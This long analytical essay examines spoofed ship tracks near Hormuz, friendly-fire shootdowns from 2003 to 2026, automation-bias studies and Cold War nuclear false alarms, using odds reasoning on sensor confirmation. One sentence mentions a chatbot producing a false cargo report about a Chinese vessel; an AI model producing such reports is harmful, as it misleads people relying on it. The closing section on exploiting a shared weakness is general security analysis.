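False positions have appeared around the Strait of Hormuz during a war between the United States and Iran. In March 2026, interference near the United Arab Emirates made ships seem to sail in straight lines towards the strait. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reported that satellite navigation was disrupted more than 600 times in 24 hours and that officials advised crews to rely more on radar and eyesight. By November, jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026).

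Most deliberate fakery there hides real voyages. A tanker may appear to load in Saudi Arabia when it is loading in Iran. Lloyd's List estimates that oil and gas carriers fake about half of their reported calls at the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair.

In late November 2026, four months into a renewed US blockade of Iranian ports, tracking sites showed a supertanker called Khat Shekan, Persian for "Line Breaker", that appeared to sail out past the US Navy. It had no record of earlier voyages and no International Maritime Organization number, which a ship keeps for life, according to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026). MarineTraffic concluded that the signal was fake. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that satellite images showed no such ship and that its call sign belonged to a chemical tanker in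 Spain.

This was a harder test than the fake voyage to Sevastopol, because US forces were already firing on blockade runners. At about the same time, President Trump said that Iranian ships trying to break through would end up "at the bottom of the sea". Pavithran reported in *Fact-check* that on 26 November a US aircraft disabled the Pacific Archer, a real ship that had left an Iranian port, bringing the number of ships disabled to six. Yet there is no report of any military action against the phantom.

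The way the blockade works explains this. *What to know about 'ship spoofing' by Iran-linked vessel* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes US officials as saying that the navy could use warships, drones and surveillance aircraft, and it warns ships by radio before using force. A phantom ship would not respond to the warnings. The crew of the tanker Lexie also ignored warnings before US forces disabled it in June, according to CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East. But an aircraft sent to fire at a phantom's engines would find no ship there.

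Whoever created the phantom may not have wanted a military response. Iranian state media had announced in July that another tanker had broken the blockade, which the United States denied. Hilotin wrote in *Iran says tanker 'broke' blockade* that a successful breakout could be a "powerful propaganda victory" for Iran. The name "Line Breaker" fits such propaganda, but nobody has traced the signal to Iran or anyone else.

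### When software merges the feeds

A person who sees a warship on a website can check whether radar shows it too. Software that merges AIS with other feeds must also compare them, and that check may fail if it treats copies of the same data as separate sources. Database operators sell and share their data, so a single inserted track can arrive through several providers.

Suppose the odds that a foreign destroyer is in a forbidden stretch of water are 1 to 1,000 before any report, and each independent report multiplies those odds by 20. Three such reports raise the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If all three come from the same database, they count as only one, and the correct odds are 1 to 50, or about 2%. Counting them separately is a common-cause error, and counting a fourth copy would make it worse.

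An empty radar screen can correct much of the mistake. If the radar would detect a destroyer 95% of the time and rarely shows ships that do not exist, seeing nothing multiplies the odds that one is there by about 0.05, which lowers even the mistaken 89% to 29%. But the software has to treat the empty screen as evidence, because a program that only adds up sightings would stay at 89%.

False information about a real ship, such as a stolen identity or a false report about its cargo, is harder to catch because radar and cameras confirm that the ship is there. In 2026, a chatbot produced a false cargo report about a Chinese vessel.

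Software can also look for anomalies, such as a ship that jumps to another position or stops broadcasting. Its designers then have to decide whether an anomaly is a reason to distrust the data or to suspect the ship. Suspecting the ship is risky near Hormuz, where many honest crews have good reason to stop broadcasting. JMIC (2026), an advisory from the Joint Maritime Information Center, warned that Iranian forces were putting particular pressure on ships that kept AIS on. Hilotin's *Hormuz shipping mystery* reported that tankers carrying Saudi oil were switching it off.

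*SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) tested software that searches AIS data for signs of false satellite-navigation signals. The software found recurring patterns near Kaliningrad, St Petersburg and Murmansk, but it also flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may have been false alarms caused by ordinary data faults. Windward, which sells ship-tracking software, warns in *The TRUE Value of Avoiding FALSE Positives* that investigating every red flag by hand would take "an army of people". Careful fakes may raise no flag at all. Most of the false warship tracks appeared only where a navy would normally use AIS, and Bergman needed a set of known fakes to find the others.

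### What satellites and signatures can check

Radar satellites are the best public check on a false track, but the one Bergman used passes over a given place in Europe only about every other day. If its passes are unrelated to the timing of the fake, a 12-hour track has about a 25% chance of coinciding with a pass, and a one-hour track about 2%. The satellite reliably detects ships longer than 50 metres, though rough seas can interfere, and it may miss the small boats that worry a warship's crew most. Its images can show afterwards whether a ship was there, but a commander with minutes to decide needs radar or an aircraft on the spot.

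Humphreys proposes adding a digital signature to each AIS message. The ship would sign with a secret key, and anyone could use a matching public key to check that the message came from the holder of that key and that nobody had changed it. Satellite-navigation systems can authenticate their signals in a similar way. In 2025, the European Union added such a protection to its own system, Galileo, gCaptain reported. Each method stops some kinds of deception and does nothing about others:

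| Deception | Signed AIS messages | Authenticated navigation signals | Radar satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider broadcasts in another ship's name | Expose it | No effect | Shows empty sea |
| Crew broadcasts a false position | No effect | No effect | Shows empty sea |
| Counterfeit signal misleads the ship's receiver | No effect | Often expose it | Shows empty sea |
| Track inserted into a database | Expose it, if the database checks signatures | No effect | Shows empty sea |

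A signature proves who sent a message, but the crew of a sanctioned tanker could still sign a false position. Signing would also require new or updated equipment on many ships, and until nearly all of them had it, databases would have to accept unsigned messages or leave out much of the world's traffic. Authenticated navigation signals help only receivers that check them, and jammers can still block them.

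Signed position broadcasts would help warships mainly by making false accounts of their movements less believable. A signed record of Defender's real passage would have been strong evidence against a faked version. But a navy that wants to hide its ships will often broadcast nothing, leaving no signed track to compare with the fake.

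## Friendly aircraft shot down in error, 2003 to 2026

A military aircraft has to hide its position from the enemy and still let its own side's missile crews recognise it. Forces usually identify friendly aircraft with a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar station, ship or fighter sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply shows that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply could mean either an enemy aircraft or a friendly one with a broken transponder.

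Between 2003 and 2026, American and allied forces shot down seven friendly aircraft in the five incidents described here. There is no public evidence that anyone caused these errors on purpose. The incidents provide considerable evidence about misclassification and the decision to fire, but little about whether an outsider can change a sensor's input.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery used software that tracks and classifies incoming objects. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at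 the battery. The Tornado did not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The British inquiry found faults in the equipment, the rules and the training:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met them simply by starting its descent.
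- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could see little of what was happening elsewhere in the sky.
- Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

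US Central Command reached a narrower conclusion than the British inquiry. It blamed the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had kept to the rules, but judged them too weak to protect a friendly aircraft.

Failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal was weak evidence of a threat, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If 1% of friendly aircraft fail to answer and missiles never answer, there are about 40 unanswering friendly aircraft for every missile, so a track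 that doesn't answer has only a 2.4% chance of being a threat. To raise that chance to 90%, its flight path would have to be 360 times as likely for a missile as for a friendly aircraft. The criteria for identifying a missile were probably far less selective than that, because an aircraft in an ordinary descent could meet them. The true failure rate may also have been higher than 1%, because the board found that encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises.

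After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could not fire until someone switched them to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how this check failed. Electromagnetic interference created the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the software fires at a ballistic missile unless an operator stops it, so the order led to a launch. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor shot it down, killing the pilot.

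This incident is the closest of those described here to a false-target attack, because a stray signal led to a launch although nobody had consciously decided to fire. It does not show that an adversary could produce such a track at will, let alone at a chosen moment.

It is less clear how automated the Tornado engagement was. Hawley blames both shootdowns largely on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, in which a person must approve each launch. The British account, in which the crew had a minute to decide, fits semi-automatic mode better. Most likely, a person approved the shot at the Tornado and the software fired at the F/A-18.

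By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. Only about one coalition flight in 20,000 was hit this way. The Defense Science Board concluded that the system's "largely automatic" operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky crowded with friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. The board also recorded that a US pilot fired at a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

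The Air Force then stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot units shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. In Hawley's view, the new rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, and the loss of protection went unnoticed only because Iraq fired no more missiles.

### USS Gettysburg and the missing friends

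The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job at sea, but the Navy trains its crews to rely more on their own judgement than the Army's Patriot crews did. Even so, on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected and survived, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni group that was attacking the carrier and its escorts that night.

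The ship's equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16, a data link that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF system had broken down repeatedly. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had just taken over and did not know about the IFF fault. The two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Marine Corps Times (2025).

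The cruiser's own IFF fault was potentially worse than a fault on a single aircraft. If a ship cannot receive IFF replies, all friendly aircraft appear not to respond, so the lack of a reply does not help distinguish friendly tracks from hostile ones. Operators can allow for this only if they know about the fault.

Investigators also judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer running the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The crew fired the two missiles within about a minute of each other, so even a fairly quick order might have come too late for the second jet. Task & Purpose reported that the investigation also found "physiological and psychological factors" that may have impaired the crew's understanding of events.

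The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames poor joint training, weak support for the captain and a lack of cohesion, but does not mention the faulty equipment. Yet Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem had affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The most plausible explanation is that the equipment failed to mark the jets as friendly, and the crew then mistook them for the threat they were expecting.

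### Three jets over Kuwait, one near Hormuz

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US-Iran war, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. The phrase can suggest ground-launched missiles, and an early commentary in New Lines Magazine treated the incident as a warning about automated weapons.

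The next day, people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter and no longer favoured the ground-based missile theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival pointed to a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. The former pilot found the error "perplexing" because a pilot should first send an IFF signal and, if no friendly reply comes, identify the aircraft by eye. Blaming a fighter does not strictly contradict the earlier account, because fighters are part of a country's air defences.

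Iran later claimed some of the credit. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reported that three men presented as Iranian pilots told state television in June that they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait at less than 50 feet (15 metres) to bomb an American base. They said the raid had confused the Kuwaitis so much that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15s. The men had a motive to exaggerate, but the American statement also mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft. They did not claim to have planned the confusion. If their story is true, it would show that a real attack can make crews fire at friendly aircraft, but it would not be an example of an invented threat doing so.

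Binnie also noted that nobody had corroborated a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three jets. In September, the Congressional Research Service still listed them as lost to friendly fire (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*). If the reports of a fighter are right, the error was mainly human, and the pilot may have been close enough to see the jets. A fault in the fighter's IFF or in the F-15s' transponders may have contributed.

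The latest case is even less clear. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. Two days later, in its first public explanation, the US military preliminarily blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Slayton (2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*) reported that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats and that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. An anonymous US official confirmed Iranian officials' earlier statement that American forces had fired on it (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

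At the same time, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term could cover a pilot's mistake, a failed IFF check or a software error, and no public evidence yet shows which of these brought down the F-16.

### How readily people follow a machine's advice

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction or label, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The Gettysburg's crew made an error close to the second kind, because they assumed their equipment would mark friendly aircraft as friendly. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement.

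Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice on a task much like the ones in these incidents. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten aircraft with some features hidden and had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested, and they randomized whether the advice was correct.

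Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge are the most likely to rely on AI too much.

But changing an answer is not always a sign of bias. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The 23% shows how often participants deferred to advice, but it includes changes for the better as well as for the worse, so it does not show how often deferring led them to shoot at a friend.

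In a 2025 experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice (summary tables) | 14% | 23% |
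| Changed answer (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |

The paper's tables and text give different rates without explanation, but by either measure the cadets changed their answers about 40% less often. The researchers see this as a sign that military education and experience with AI can reduce automation bias. Greater skill could explain it just as well, since the cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft and so needed advice less. The two surveys were also three years apart, and 55% of the cadets invited did not complete theirs.

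The cadets cared more about how well tested the adviser was than about whether it was human. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was not, but at nearly the same rate for AI and human advisers. This is sensible, but it means that people would probably be least likely to resist a well-tested system's advice if someone had deceived the system.

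Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also cite research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Patriot's history fits this pattern. According to Hawley, its apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the Army complacent, and crews came to trust the automatic mode too much.

None of these participants was tired or under fire, and they faced no consequences for a wrong answer. The experiments show that people weigh advice differently depending on its source and their own knowledge, but we cannot use the results to estimate how often a missile crew would approve a false alert.

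### What a person in the loop can catch

A human decision before each shot does not reliably prevent such errors. A crew probably approved the shot at the Tornado, the Gettysburg's captain decided to fire, and the evidence from Kuwait suggests that a pilot fired. Of the cases with a reasonably clear account, only the F/A-18 in 2003 was shot down by a missile that nobody had meant to launch.

A human check helps only if the person has time and some information that the software lacks. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, using a symbol assigned by the software and without a wider picture of the sky. If software wrongly flags one friendly aircraft in 1,000, a reviewer who catches nine in ten of these errors reduces the rate to one in 10,000. A reviewer who mostly agrees with the screen and catches only one in ten leaves it at about one in 1,100. Either reviewer may satisfy a rule that requires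 human judgement.

Preparing people for the first role is difficult. A US general told Hawley's laboratory that a Patriot operator's job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 2003, the Army began teaching operators to question the system's classifications, but as of 2017 similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

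Defenders of automation can reply that people also misidentify targets on their own. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian ships when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military one that was descending. Greater trust in the system might have saved the airliner, even though too much trust in a machine may have contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

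That is a good argument against relying on people alone, but it does not show that removing them would be safer. Shootdowns are cases where every check failed, and the successes attract less attention. The Gettysburg's crew tracked a third friendly jet that night without firing at it, and in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a nuclear missile warning to be false.

### Why real attacks make provocation easier

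All five incidents happened while the other side was using missiles or drones. This is partly because, in peacetime, crews rarely have permission to fire and fewer combat aircraft pass overhead. The expectation of attack also matters. If the odds of a real threat are 1 to 1,000, as in the earlier examples for quiet periods, a signal that multiplies them by 20 raises the chance of a real threat to only about 2%. If an attack has already raised the odds to 1 to 10, the same signal raises the chance to 67%.

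A manipulator could therefore provoke fire most easily when crews are already defending themselves. Their equipment may be failing and their communications overloaded, so another strange track would attract less suspicion. In 2003, unplanned interference led to the shootdown of the F/A-18 under similar conditions.

A misidentification can provoke fire without widening a war. Two sides that are already fighting have less reason to escalate over another missile, and in these five incidents the victims were on the same side as the shooters. Kuwait admitted its mistake within a day, and the United States thanked Kuwaiti forces for their help. Flight 655, by contrast, belonged to the other side, and the deaths of its passengers added to a hostility between the United States and Iran that continues today. The risk of a wider war would be greatest if the misidentified aircraft belonged to a country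 that was not yet fighting but was ready to.

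## False warnings of nuclear attack and the plans to add AI

Warning systems for nuclear attack use the same detection chain as the air defences described so far, but a mistaken response could kill millions of people. American and Soviet systems produced many false warnings during the Cold War, and a Russian system produced another in 1995. No country launched a nuclear weapon in response, and there is no public evidence that anyone caused a warning on purpose. Each of the four best-known cases began with a different kind of bad input.

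### How the American system checked a warning

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, collected US warnings of missile attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), described its two-step check. Satellites first detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars on the ground then track the missile. The two sensors respond to different physical effects, so something that fools one often won't fool the other. Sunlight, for example, can look like rocket exhaust to an infrared sensor but gives a radar no echo. The check has to be quick because a land-based missile arrives in about 30 minutes and one fired from a submarine may arrive sooner.

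Officers discussed doubtful signals in up to three levels of telephone conference. Duty officers held the first, senior commanders joined the second, and the president would join the third. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, about one every four days. Four went to the second level and none to the third. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists a fifth case at the second level, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written on the day of the incident, places it below that level.

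Two of the four false warnings began with real objects. In October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) told the White House in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon's duty officer had considered a call that would have brought in the Secretary of Defense. But no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. In March 1980, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the possible impact points of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two cases, in November 1979 and June 1980, involved no missile or rocket.

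### Training data on a live display, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained in a memo to President Carter, which Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that a test scenario had entered the live warning display by mistake. NORAD's crew could not immediately tell that the warning was false, and the system automatically passed it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

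Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that the warning did not match the data coming directly from the sensors. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected nothing either, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the officers formally judged it false.

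By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. The memo is the better source on what commanders ordered because Brown wrote it within two weeks of the false alarm, though he was also defending the system.

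How the test data reached the display remains unclear. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion and says that software for testing the computers "was inexplicably transferred" to the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money. GAO reported that the government spent $16 million on a separate test facility after the false alarm.

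This is the most important of the four cases for the question of manipulation. People had written the data to look like a Soviet attack, and it entered the chain after the sensors, at the processing stage. Anyone able to insert similar data there on purpose could have expected much the same response in the first few minutes, though the incident does not show that an outsider could have done so. It does show that agreement between several screens may mean little, because one false input supplied them all. The direct feeds from the sensors exposed the error. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) argues that the warning satellites' most important function up to then had been to assure leaders that nobody had launched missiles.

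Artificial data passed for real at least four times between January 1978 and March 1980, including the event Brown called a "freak incident". *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how the commander of a Soviet radar site ran its computer in training mode in January 1978 to impress a visiting party official. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, another Soviet system treated an American missile trajectory used for calibration as real. In March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), software at a new American radar that was not yet in service mistook a simulated target for a real one.

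The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Soviet officials had surely read about it in the American press, but it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the fighters or the command post at the time. If it had not, the lack of a military reaction is weak evidence of how the Soviet Union would have behaved if it had noticed them.

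### A 46-cent chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command's staff telephoned NORAD, which saw no launches, but the duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared and then showed land-based missiles. A screen at the Pentagon then showed submarine-launched missiles.

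Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. When NORAD ran the system in the same configuration on 6 June to find the fault, the false warnings returned and some bomber crews started their engines again. Later tests could not make the chip fail, so the diagnosis is only probable.

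According to Hart and Goldwater, officers recognised the error within minutes from three clues. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts' screens did not match. The last two clues existed only because the fault was random. A manipulator would try to make every screen show the same plausible attack, as the training data had seven months earlier.

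The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure for a second-level conference was still running.

One of these alarms apparently came close to reaching the president. Robert Gates, later a CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, and a chip turning zeros into twos could have produced the figure of 2,200. That fault doesn't explain the 250, so Gates's second-hand account may be inexact.

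Opinions differ on how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, and they considered starting the bombers' engines prudent. That step protects the aircraft and is easy to reverse, so under the rule in the Iron Dome example, its threshold should be much lower than that for a launch. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views can be right, because an alert far short of a launch may still alarm the other side. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, an unnamed US official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

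NORAD made simple repairs. It changed its line checks so that they no longer resembled warnings, added error checks to its messages and gave its crew a display of what it was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. But GAO found that the false events had not stopped by 1985.

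Hart and Goldwater also warned that crews looking for the source of stray data might not recognise a real attack that followed. A deliberate burst of false alarms could therefore help to hide an attack as well as provoke a response.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. The computer apparently sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically.

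The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software. They found no fault but could not see a launch in the satellite's pictures either. Petrov reported the alarm as false. A surprise American attack seemed unlikely to him, and one with only five missiles seemed stranger still. He also distrusted the system, which had formally entered service less than a year earlier. Minutes later, ground radars had still detected nothing, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds, and the software failed to filter it out.

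This was a classification error by undamaged software processing a genuine signal. The incident is therefore good evidence for the second link of the chain, though it did not reach the third. But Petrov's reasoning would not have caught every false alarm. He doubted the warning because it showed only five missiles, and the American training data showed a mass attack.

Podvig thinks the danger of nuclear war was smaller than in the many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing one, because senior officers would probably have recognised the error anyway. In peacetime, the Soviet command system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. Even if the leadership had believed the warning, it would first have issued a "preliminary command" to open the channels for such an order. It would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to launch. Chatham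 House, a British research institute, gives Petrov's judgement more weight, but it also says that the step he helped to avoid was the preliminary command. Podvig's argument about the risk of war is more convincing, although it relies largely on memoirs and interviews because almost no Soviet documents on these incidents are public.

The Soviet Union could wait because it expected enough weapons to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. By Schelling's reasoning, a surprise attack would have gained little, so neither side needed to act on an uncertain warning. Since 2020, however, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use after "reliable data" on a missile attack, before anything explodes. Podvig suspects that this wording may be meant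 partly to keep an attacker guessing and that the old procedure remains largely in place.

### A Norwegian research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and rose to about 1,500 kilometres, which brought it into view of a Russian early-warning radar. The radar correctly detected a rocket and apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was much larger than any previously launched from the site.

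The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used the "nuclear suitcase", a terminal for talking to military leaders and sending the preliminary command. Podvig doubts this. No informed, impartial source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials only showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked the day after the launch. No account describes Yeltsin sending the preliminary command. It is therefore unclear how far up the chain of command the alarm went and which check stopped it.

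A second sensor would not have corrected this mistake, because a satellite and a radar would both have detected a large rocket but not its purpose. Similarly, every sensor correctly detects a Ukrainian drone that false navigation signals have sent into Finland. Norway changed its notification procedures after the rocket incident.

### Why a nuclear alarm is usually false

Petrov's distrust made statistical sense. Suppose an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any given day, which works out to about once in 2,700 years. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over a million days, it would raise about one correct alarm and 100 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

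The odds of an attack start at 1 to a million. An alarm is 9,900 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one (0.99/0.0001), which raises the odds to about 1 to 100. If a second sensor has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, its alarm multiplies the odds by 9,900 again, to 98 to 1, a probability of 99%. This is why the American system relied so heavily on confirmation by two kinds of sensor.

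The real system gave false alarms much more often than this imaginary sensor. It led to four second-level conferences in 18 months, or about one every 137 days. If the chance of attack were the same, about one in 7,400 such conferences would concern a real attack.

The value of the second sensor depends on whether its false alarms are independent of the first's. Suppose that 1% of the first sensor's false alarms also appear on the second, perhaps because both use the same software. The sensors would then raise a false alarm together about once in a million days, as often as a real attack happens in this example. The probability that a double alarm is real would fall from 99% to about 49%. A third sensor with the same weakness would barely raise that probability.

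| Evidence | Quiet period (daily chance of attack 1 in 1,000,000) | Crisis (daily chance 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 91% |
| Two independent sensors | 99% | 99.999% |
| Two sensors sharing 1% of false alarms | 49% | 99.9% |

In a crisis, a single alarm would be about as convincing as two independent alarms in a quiet period. That column assumes that false alarms become no more frequent in a crisis, but they may well increase if commanders make the system more sensitive, as Israel's air force did in 2018, or if a manipulator waits until then to trigger them.

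### Why a manipulator would look for a shared weakness

If an attacker has to deceive a satellite and a radar separately, with a 5% chance of success against each, the chance of deceiving both is 0.25%. If both signals pass through one vulnerable computer, a single attack on it has a 5% chance of deceiving everyone who relies on it. That attack is 20 times as likely to work, and the two false signals would look like independent confirmation.

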